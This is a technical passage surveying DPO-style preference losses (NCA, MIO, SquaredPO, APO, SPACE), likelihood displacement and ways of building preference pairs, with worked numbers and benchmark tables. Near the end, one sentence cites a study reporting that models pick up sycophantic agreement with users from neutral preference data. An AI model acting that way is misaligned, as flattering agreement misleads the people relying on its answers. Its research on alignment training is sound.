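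Squeezing also suggests that the lost probability moves to the responses the model was already most likely to write, whereas the overlap condition doesn't indicate where it goes. In a refusal experiment, those responses could be other polite refusals or helpful answers, depending on the model.

### Displacement and wrong rankings

DPO can also leave two responses in the wrong order, as it did with the earlier pair that started at −50 and −40. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that tuned models often still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, even on their own training data. *Unintentional Unalignment* treats this as a separate failure from displacement, and either can occur without the other. The earlier pair stayed in the wrong order even though its preferred response gained probability. In the pair at −45 and −60,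 the preferred response lost probability, but the order is right.

Wrong rankings are hard to correct because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks well before the model ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 in log-probability and $\beta=0.1$, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin passes 2. By then the loss is below 0.127, and the pair's weight has dropped to about a quarter of its starting value.

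### Removing pairs and protecting the preferred response

The most direct remedy is to leave out the pairs that cause the drop in probability. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss, though many of those pairs only compared one refusal with another, so the model could learn little from them about whether to refuse.

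Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use such pairs without applying a margin loss to them. They select pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model, which isn't the same test as a high CHES score. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. They train on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO or a similar loss. They report better win rates on several families of models, and their likelihood measurements are consistent with less displacement.

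Adding a supervised fine-tuning term is simpler. If the term has weight $\lambda$, the upward push on the preferred log-probability grows by $\lambda$, while the downward push on the rejected one stays the same. In the CPO loss, $\lambda$ is 1, and with $\beta=0.1$ the contrastive term's push never exceeds 0.1. The fine-tuning term therefore dominates, which helps explain why it mattered so much in the translation experiments. In the refusal experiment, a fine-tuning term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

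*Smaug* proposed a related loss, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the preferred response's probability falls. The penalty's strength is a hyperparameter, like the weight on the fine-tuning term.

Huang and colleagues weaken the downward push instead. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number between 0 and 1. This multiplier stays at 1 until the margin reaches a target that grows with the length of the responses. In the running example, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.8. With a target of 0.4, the multiplier would be 0.5, so the push on the rejected response would be half the push on the preferred one. The two pushes on a shared opening would then no longer cancel out, and the opening would get a net upward push. They report that this reversed the fall in the preferred response's reward in InternVL3, a vision-language model, although they trained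 on a private dataset.

### NCA: scoring each response against a fixed point

NCA, the absolute loss introduced earlier, replaces the margin with a separate term for each response. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r^-)$$

where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards. The first term raises the preferred response's reward and the second holds it back. The third lowers the rejected response's reward. The derivatives are

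$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat r^+}=\tfrac32\,\sigma(\hat r^+)-1,\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat r^-}=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\hat r^-)$$

The loss stops raising the probability of the preferred response when $\sigma(\hat r^+)=\tfrac23$, or $\hat r^+=\log 2\approx0.693$. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the response is then $2^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model. Beyond this point, the loss lowers its probability. The threshold is a 1,024-fold increase with $\beta=0.1$ and a doubling with $\beta=1$.

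| Implicit rewards (preferred, rejected) | DPO: push up, push down | NCA: push up, push down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (before training) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| −0.5 and −1.8 (the running example) | 0.214, 0.214 | 0.434, 0.071 |
| 0.693 and −1.8 | 0.076, 0.076 | 0, 0.071 |

At the very start of training, NCA pushes in the same direction as DPO at half the strength, so displacement can begin in the same way. The two methods differ once the preferred response has lost probability. In the running example, NCA then pushes the preferred response up about six times as hard as it pushes the rejected response down, while DPO always pushes the two equally hard.

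Displacement can still happen with NCA. In the running example, the NCA loss also falls, from 1.386 to 1.288, because suppressing the rejected response lowers the loss by more than the drop in the preferred response's probability raises it. But suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss by at most 0.347. With $\beta=0.1$, this means that if a pair's NCA loss has fallen at all, its preferred response can have become at most about 5,100 times less likely, whereas DPO's loss can fall however unlikely the preferred response becomes.

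*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* shows that, in the ideal case of unlimited model capacity, the best response never ends up with a negative implicit reward under NCA, which isn't guaranteed for DPO. In the paper's training runs on preference pairs, the preferred responses lost probability under DPO but not under NCA.

Vu and colleagues' speech experiments give some independent support. With human recordings as the preferred responses and $\beta=0.1$, NCA raised the preferred speech's log-probability by 0.033 per token, while DPO lowered it by 0.348. When $\beta$ was reduced to 0.01, DPO's word error rate rose to 29.78%, while NCA's was 3.67%, slightly better than before training. This comparison covers only two values of $\beta$ on one speech model, and the same $\beta$ can exert different amounts of training pressure under different losses.

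### MIO is the same loss

Lv and colleagues propose a loss called MIO (mutual information optimisation), which they derive from a way of estimating mutual information. In their analysis of its stability, they write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIO}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\hat r^+}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\hat r^+}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\hat r^-}\big)$$

Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, this loss matches the pairwise NCA loss term by term. The version they present first has no $\beta$, so it is NCA with $\beta=1$. They also find the same turning point, at $\sigma(\hat r^+)=\tfrac23$. Their experiments are therefore further tests of NCA, even though they list it as a competing method.

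The first test uses a toy model, a small network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses serve as preferred, four as rejected, and two never appear in training. When the rejected responses started with moderate probabilities, the preferred ones lost little probability under DPO. When the rejected responses became very unlikely, DPO lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses together, but MIO did not. The squeezing effect and the argument from unequal gradients explain this pattern equally well, so the test can't show which is correct. Lv and colleagues also note that the toy model is trained on the same data repeatedly, unlike a language model trained for one pass.

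They then trained Mistral-7B on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred responses' implicit rewards rose under MIO and fell under DPO. These are some of the benchmark scores, in per cent. KTO trains on separate good and bad labels instead of pairs.

| Method | GSM8K | Minerva Math | AQuA-RAT | MATH-Hard | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.29 | 8.80 | 19.29 | 2.72 | 39.94 |
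| DPO | 36.47 | 8.14 | 19.69 | 2.72 | 43.65 |
| KTO | 41.75 | 10.38 | 21.65 | 3.43 | 43.39 |
| NCA | 37.68 | 8.92 | 18.50 | 2.49 | 39.68 |
| MIO | 40.16 | 9.08 | 24.83 | 3.57 | 43.42 |

MIO came first on five of the eight benchmarks in the full comparison, twice by only 0.03 points. But it beat NCA by 2.48 points on GSM8K and by 6.33 on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems. Because MIO and NCA have the same objective, these gaps must come from the settings, such as $\beta$ or the learning rate, or from chance variation between runs. Lv and colleagues list the values of $\beta$ they tried for NCA but not for MIO, and they report no error bars.

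The gap between MIO's own scores also undermines the rest of the comparison. MIO leads DPO by 3.69 points on GSM8K and 5.14 on AQuA-RAT, which is about the same size as that gap. IPO scored just 3.71% on GSM8K, far below the 32.29% of the model before preference training, which suggests it was badly configured. The training curves are better evidence than the benchmark scores because they directly show the loss's effect on the preferred responses.

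### Replacing the KL divergence

NCA changes how the loss treats each response. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back a step further and change the penalty in the RLHF objective. An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions by applying a function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and averaging over the reference model's responses. The KL divergence is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another $f$ gives

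$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+)-\beta f'(t^-)\big)$$

For KL, $f'(t)=\log t+1$, and the ones cancel to give the DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues prove that $f$ doesn't need to be convex (curving upwards everywhere), as earlier work had required. For well-behaved functions, the derivation works exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

They then ask which functions protect the preferred response. The DPO loss involves only responses in the data, so it can also be derived from an objective that penalizes changes to those responses alone and lets the model move probability anywhere else without penalty. Suppose some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in the data, which is very likely when there are only two responses per prompt. Then the best solution to this objective gives every response in the data a ratio no higher than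 the point where $f$ is smallest. For KL that point is $1/e$, so even the preferred response drops to 37% of its original probability or less. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues prove only that this condition is necessary, so a function that meets it might still allow displacement.

Their example, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. Its derivative is $\log t/t$, so the loss is DPO with $\beta$ divided by each response's own ratio $t$. With $\beta=0.1$, a rejected response that becomes 20 times less likely has a score of −6.0, compared with −0.3 under DPO. A modest drop therefore brings the loss close to zero, leaving little pressure to lower the response's probability further. The preferred response's score peaks when the response is $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the reference model, and further increases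 make the loss worse. This limit is much tighter than NCA's 1,024-fold rise.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries from before and after training. The table also includes χPO, which uses a different f-divergence.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
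| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

The preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO.

SquaredPO clearly prevents the damage from repeated training, but it hardly improves the model. DPO after one pass has the highest win rate in the table, so stopping early would have worked at least as well here. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so it may perform better than these figures suggest.

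## Where preferred and rejected responses come from

The choice of loss affects how far a model moves, but the pairs largely determine the direction. To see why, suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of features $f_i$, such as its length or its number of factual errors. With the logistic loss, one training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big(f_i^+-f_i^-\big)$$

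where $m$ is the margin. A feature with the same value in both responses cancels out. A feature that favours the preferred response in some pairs and the rejected one in others mostly averages out, though it adds noise. If a feature differs in the same direction in most pairs, the model learns it, whether or not it had anything to do with people's preferences.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a purely stylistic feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with two or three headings and counted how many headings the model then wrote.

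| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

After DPO training in which responses with three headings were preferred to responses with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The DPO formula depends only on the difference between the two heading counts, so nothing in it makes training stop at three.

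Length is a more common problem because a judge choosing the pairs can favour wordier answers, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues note in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024).

### Comparing samples

The oldest way to make pairs is to sample several responses to a prompt and ask people which they prefer, as with the Reddit summaries. This worked well for summarisation, but human labels are expensive, and nobody controls how the samples differ. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, the two responses are replies to the same Reddit post and may have little else in common.

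Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with a language model. Two samples from the same model are often about equally good, which makes them hard for a weak judge to label. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. One response suggests posting it in a tweet, and the other suggests wording it more generally. Both are unethical, but LLaMA-7B, the judge, gave the second a 58% chance of being better. About 60% of its labels were even closer to 50%. A preference model trained on such labels agreed with people about harmlessness in only 35.6% of test pairs, which is worse than guessing.

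### Opposed prompts

Yang and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), makes the two responses differ on purpose. The same model answers each request twice, once after a prompt that asks for a harmless response and once after a prompt that asks for a harmful one. The first answer automatically becomes the preferred response, so the method needs no judge. The two prompts should differ in little besides words such as "harmless" and "harmful", because any other difference could also show up in the responses.

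For the insulting claim, the harmless prompt produced a warning that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life, while the harmful prompt produced encouragement to go ahead without justification. RLCD then trains a preference model on these pairs and uses it to train the language model with PPO, as in ordinary RLHF.

When LLaMA-7B generated the training pairs, people preferred RLCD's responses to RLAIF's by 5.62 to 3.38 for harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 for helpfulness, where each pair of scores adds up to 9. With LLaMA-30B, the scores were closer, at 4.71 to 4.29 for harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 for helpfulness. RLCD's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from not relying on a weak model to judge responses.

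In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses but asked the model to relabel them, replacing the labels that came from the opposed prompts. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the original labels 86% of the time at 7 billion parameters, but only 55% at 30 billion. On story outlines, relabelling was better at the larger size. Opposed prompts give clearer labels but fewer close comparisons, and a stronger labelling model can make use of close comparisons.

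Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), use opposed prompts both to generate response pairs and to score them. Their method, DLMA, generates each pair as RLCD does, then computes the probability of each response under both prompts. A harmless response should be relatively more likely under the prompt that asks for harmlessness, so DLMA uses these probabilities to score how clearly the two responses differ. It then trains the model on the pairs with DPO, taking this score into account.

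When GPT-4 judged the responses, DLMA's win rate against the baselines exceeded its loss rate by an average of 35.6 percentage points on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 33.9 points on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and 27 points on the helpfulness part. Liu and colleagues also report that DLMA could surpass RLHF without human preference labels.

Opposed prompts work less well with models that have had safety training. *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (Katz-Samuels, Li et al., 2024) reports that asking such models for a bad response often produced either a good one or a refusal. A good response makes the "rejected" label meaningless, and a refusal is too easy to tell apart from a real answer.

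### Models of different strength

Another way to avoid a judge is to assume that a stronger model writes better responses. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) paired responses from GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT, treating the stronger model's response as the preferred one. Easy pairs matched GPT-4 with InstructGPT, and hard pairs matched ChatGPT with InstructGPT. DPO worked better when training started with easy pairs and moved on to hard ones than when it used only easy pairs. Starting with hard pairs generally gave worse results than using one kind of pair throughout. Every run had the same number of pairs and training steps, so the improvement didn't come from more data.

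Two models also differ in tone, format and length, and a contrastive loss can't separate these differences from differences in quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. Even at the best DPO checkpoint, the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, fell by 5.0 points. Plain fine-tuning on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so the answers themselves didn't cause the drop.

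*PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines six kinds of contrast so that no single pattern dominates. GPT-4 and PairRM, a reward model that compares responses, then checked 200 of the resulting pairs. The last two columns show the percentage of pairs for which each model agreed with the intended label.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | GPT-4 | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt prefix asks for a good response | Prefix asks for a bad one | 75.5 | 56.5 |
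| Prompt contains good examples | Prompt contains bad examples | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Model first thinks about how to answer well | Model first thinks about how to answer badly | 91.5 | 85.5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | Yi-6B-Chat, a smaller version | 88.0 | 73.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | Vicuna-33B, a lower-ranked model | 84.0 | 65.5 |
| Model's revision of its answer | Its first attempt | 55.5 | 50.5 |

The clearest labels came from asking a model to first think about what makes an answer good or bad, while asking it to improve its own answer gave labels little better than chance.

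DPO on PopAlign's combined pairs raised Yi-6B-Chat's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.8% to 19.0%. RLCD's pairs reached 16.9%, and the preference labels that came with the dataset reached 15.8%. On Arena-Hard, the dataset's labels did slightly better than PopAlign's pairs, at 5.7% against 5.5%. PopAlign also makes six pairs per instruction where RLCD makes one, so some of its lead may come from the amount of data.

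### Minimal edits

The problem with all these methods is that the two responses differ in many ways at once. Contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), developed by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, tries to limit the differences to those that matter. The model being trained writes a response, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision is the preferred response and the original is the rejected one.

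In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer at one point gives the number of Paris restaurants as two instead of three. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline of the answer. But it also adds a passage about Paris as a culinary capital, so training on even this pair could make a model's answers longer.

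The edits are not very small on average either. CLAIR's paired responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens and were an average of 1,108 single-character edits apart. Two samples from the same model shared 39% of their tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers shared 24% with the Llama answers they were paired with.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also argue that the right loss depends on how good the preferred responses are compared with the model. If the pairs contain responses worth 8 and 6 out of 10, and the model already writes responses worth 9, making the preferred response more likely could make the model worse. They therefore propose two losses, which they call anchored preference optimisation (APO):

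$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r^+)+\sigma(\hat r^-),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r^+)-\sigma(\hat r^+-\hat r^-)$$

APO-zero pushes the preferred response's implicit reward up and the rejected one's down, which suits preferred responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down is for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own, and aims to lower both rewards, the rejected one more than the preferred one. With the earlier implicit rewards of −0.5 for the preferred response and −1.8 for the rejected one, APO-zero pushes the preferred reward up with a strength of 0.235 and the rejected reward down with a strength of 0.122. APO-down pushes the preferred reward down with a strength of 0.067 and the rejected reward down with a strength of 0.168.

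To compare the losses, the team built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. The table gives the largest improvement in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, with the June 2024 version first. For the sampled pairs, GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama's own responses, while UltraFeedback already included judgments of the responses from other models.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
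|---|---|---|---|
| Judged samples from other models | 1.10, 4.30 | 0.80, 4.65 | 2.70, 4.80 |
| Judged samples from Llama itself | 4.00, 5.20 | 4.65, 5.35 | 3.65, 4.25 |
| CLAIR revisions | 0.55, 5.05 | 7.65, 5.95 | −1.05, −1.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's answers over Llama's | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | −6.50, 1.65 |

CLAIR with APO-zero has the best result on both versions of the benchmark. But each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself, so chance can inflate it. APO-zero's lead over DPO on CLAIR's pairs drops from 7.1 points on the June questions to 0.9 on the August ones. Averaged over all checkpoints, the lead is 4.6 points in June and 1.6 in August, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than 7.1 points.

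### Turning a good response into a near miss

Changing the instruction can also turn an existing response into a rejected one. Katz-Samuels and colleagues start with an instruction such as "Give me 3 examples of sports" and the response "Hockey, basketball, football". A language model then adds a requirement, in this case alphabetical order, and writes a new response, "Basketball, football, hockey". For the new instruction, the new response is preferred and the old one is rejected. The old response is a hard negative because it meets every requirement but one.

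The method, evolutionary contrastive distillation (ECD), repeats this for several rounds, so instructions accumulate requirements. It draws each change from 22 types, covering areas such as tone, format and numerical reasoning. It uses another prompt to check the quality of each new response before adding the pair to the dataset. Nobody has to judge which response is better, because the instruction changed in a known way.

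Katz-Samuels and colleagues used Claude 2 to make about 104,000 ECD pairs, then trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them with DPO. On IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether responses follow instructions, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 48.6% to 62.7% under the benchmark's lenient scoring. Training on RLAIF pairs instead gave 47.0%, and training on RLCD pairs gave 49.5%. The comparison favours ECD because IFEval tests explicit requirements, and ECD's evolved instructions contain many more of these than the original instructions that the other methods used.

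A separate test shows that the contrast itself matters. Katz-Samuels and colleagues reached 59.3% by training with DPO on a mixture of 30,000 ECD pairs and UltraFeedback, but only 49.0% by fine-tuning on the preferred ECD responses. The benefit is narrow, though. Training on ECD pairs alone barely raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate, from 10.0% to 10.4%, and slightly lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

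### The model's own output as the rejected response

Self-play needs no preference labels, only good responses written by people or a stronger model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced this approach as SPIN. For each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset, SPIN treats the existing response as preferred and the current model's response as rejected. After each round of training, the updated model writes the rejected responses for the next round. SPIN's loss depends on the margin between log-ratios, and in its logistic form it is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference.

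The first round did about as well as DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and the second did better on most of the datasets tested. Later rounds can undo these gains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that the relative loss causes this. As the model improves, its responses come to resemble the good ones. If the two texts are identical, the margin is zero, so every possible model has the same logistic loss, $\log 2$.

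They replace the relative loss with noise-contrastive estimation, treating the good responses as data and the previous model's responses as noise. With one generated response per good one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\log\sigma(r^+)-\log\sigma(-r^-),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the two texts are identical, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are equal, and the absolute loss is lowest when both are zero. It is 1.39 there and rises to 1.63 if the model makes the text $e$ times more likely. The absolute loss therefore discourages the model from changing the text's likelihood, while the relative loss is unaffected by such a change.

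This argument requires the two texts in a pair to be identical, but they usually differ even when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the good ones. A change in the model then raises the margin in some pairs and lowers it in others by the same amount. The logistic loss rises more for a negative margin than it falls for a positive one of the same size, so the average loss goes up and the current model is still the best one. A vanishing objective therefore probably doesn't explain all of SPIN's instability.

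Likelihood displacement is a more convincing explanation. In the first round of SPIN, the good responses lost probability while the margin grew. Under SPACE they gained it. The average scores of Mistral-7B on ten benchmarks, which started at 48.42%, also diverged:

| Round | SPIN | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

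*SPACE* reports that training on 50,000 good responses this way beat ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000. Using newly generated rejected responses mattered more than using many of them. When training continued on the first round's responses, the score levelled off below the second round's. Generating seven responses per prompt instead of one raised the first round's score by 0.9 points but made no difference by the third round.

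### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can improve from a pair of responses no better than its own, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way. Fine-tuning on only the better response would leave the model no better or make it worse. Self-play, in contrast, assumes that the preferred response is better than what the model can already write.

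They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They then trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the 3B model's, so no training response was better than it could write. This raised its average to 64.3, whereas reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small but in the predicted direction.

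The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model that precedes preference training in the open Tülu 3 recipe. The original recipe has GPT-4o choose among responses from several strong models, at a cost of about \$10,000 for the labels. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but always preferred a small model's response to that of an even smaller one. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

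| Preference data | Average of the model writing preferred responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The Qwen pairs gave the best result, but the Llama pairs are cleaner evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 3B matches Tülu overall but scores 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against Tülu's 31.2%. Tülu's rise to 42.6% on MATH could therefore come partly from imitating a model that is better at math. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7% on GSM8K, slightly below Tülu's 76.0%, yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 81.5%.

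A proof for a simple classifier shows how this is possible. A student model and two teachers each draw a straight boundary between two classes, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between a model's direction and the correct one. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,n$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ to the better and worse teachers. The quantity $n$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's own errors. Suppose $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.3$ and $\alpha_r=0.1$, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 60% and 53%. The student can improve as long as $n$ is below 0.09.

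With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $n$ is usually tiny. Training must still stop before the student learns the teachers' errors. Language models often learn from similar text, so their errors may be less independent than the proof's typical case requires.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea to a reasoning model. The developers built a preference dataset, Dolci Think DPO, by pairing responses that were no longer useful for further fine-tuning with deliberately worse ones. They report gains beyond those from supervised fine-tuning.

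Later results are less favourable to using just one pair of models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on pairs from several such combinations. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for the original OLMo 2 preference data, which mixes responses from many models. For Gemma2-2B-it, the gain was 3.83 points with the original data and 1.64 with pairs that preferred Qwen3 4B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's. These models are smaller than Tülu, but the results suggest that a gap in quality isn't enough if every pair carries the same two models' habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can also pick up an unwanted tendency to agree with the user from pairs whose content is neutral.

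### Similar pairs and likelihood displacement

Minimal edits give the cleanest signal because they isolate the intended difference. But they also make the two responses similar, and similar internal representations promote likelihood displacement, so minimal edits could be the method most likely to lower the preferred response's probability.

Token overlap doesn't explain the displacement in CLAIR's experiments, although the scores fit this worry. DPO gained only 0.55 points on the June questions, while APO-zero gained 7.65. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO first raised the implicit rewards and later lowered them on all four datasets, including those with little overlap between responses. Training looked very similar on CLAIR's pairs and on GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers, although paired responses share 43% of their tokens in the first and 24% in the second. *Unintentional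 Unalignment* likewise found that edit distance didn't predict displacement, while the similarity of internal vectors did.

Plain DPO can still work when the rejected responses are nearly correct. ECD's are nearly correct by design, and DPO on them raised IFEval accuracy by 14 points. Katz-Samuels and colleagues didn't report the likelihoods, so displacement may have occurred without doing harm.

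Whether lowering the probability of preferred responses does harm seems to depend on how good they are. When they came mostly from models weaker than Llama, APO-down, which lowers their probability, worked best. When they were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, APO-down made Llama worse and APO-zero worked best. Geng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Tülu on responses from 21 pairs of Qwen models. Larger gaps in quality generally helped, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, but preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse. In those cases both responses lost probability, and both were much better than Tülu's own, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

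Keeping the likelihood of the preferred response from falling, with a loss such as APO-zero or an added fine-tuning term, therefore matters most when a stronger model creates the pairs through minimal edits. None of these experiments tested this directly by varying the similarity of the pairs while keeping the gap in quality fixed.

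## Contrastive learning inside RLHF, and whether the two are the same

RLHF includes a contrastive loss, since the reward model trains on InfoNCE with a single negative. It is harder to settle whether the reinforcement learning stage is also contrastive. Some researchers have added contrastive parts to RLHF, while others claim that the whole method was already contrastive.

### A second contrastive loss for the reward model

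In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worried that reward models separate preferred from rejected responses by superficial features. When they plotted a reward model's internal vectors, those for preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They therefore trained Llama 2 7B reward models on the usual loss plus a weighted contrastive loss from representation learning.

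The added loss doesn't use the preference labels. One version applies SimCSE, the dropout-based method that Gao and colleagues developed for sentences, to whole responses. Another uses SwAV, an image method that clusters vectors and trains the network to predict the cluster of one copy of an input from another copy. Each method also has a variant that works on the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses instead of on single responses.

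The extra loss improved accuracy slightly. Averaged over four datasets, the reward models agreed with people 64.8% of the time without it and 65.5% to 65.9% with it. No variant gained more than 0.9 points on the two familiar datasets, but the largest gains on the two unfamiliar ones were 2.6 and 2.3 points. This is consistent with the idea that better vectors help a reward model generalise.

The language models trained with these reward models improved more. On Arena-Hard they scored 54.1 to 56.8, where 50 means equal to PPO with the ordinary reward model, but their answers were 7% to 17% longer. On harmlessness, the SimCSE version reportedly beat ordinary PPO in 66% of comparisons and tied in 27%. The other three variants won 9% to 23% and tied in 67% to 86%, so the paper may have swapped the SimCSE version's wins and ties.

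### Rewards measured against a baseline

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Before reinforcement learning starts, the SFT model writes $k$ responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. PPO then uses the difference between a new response's reward and their average:

$$r_{\text{contrast}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r(x,y_j^{\text{base}})$$

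If the new response has a reward of 3.2 and the baseline responses average 2.5, the contrastive reward is 0.7. On another prompt, a reward of 1.0 against an average of −0.5 gives 1.5, so the response with the lower raw reward counts as the bigger improvement.

Shen and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline makes training robust to errors in the reward model. However, the baseline is constant for each prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which model is optimal. If the reward model scores a bad response above a good one, the bad response still scores higher after the subtraction. Their theorem describes the average size of the contrastive reward, which doesn't determine the direction of training.

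The subtraction can still reduce noise. Without it, PPO's value function has to learn the typical reward for each prompt. Shen and colleagues' version of PPO also divides rewards by their running standard deviation, and differences between prompts inflate that deviation. Steadier training, which they list among the benefits, is therefore the most plausible explanation for any improvement.

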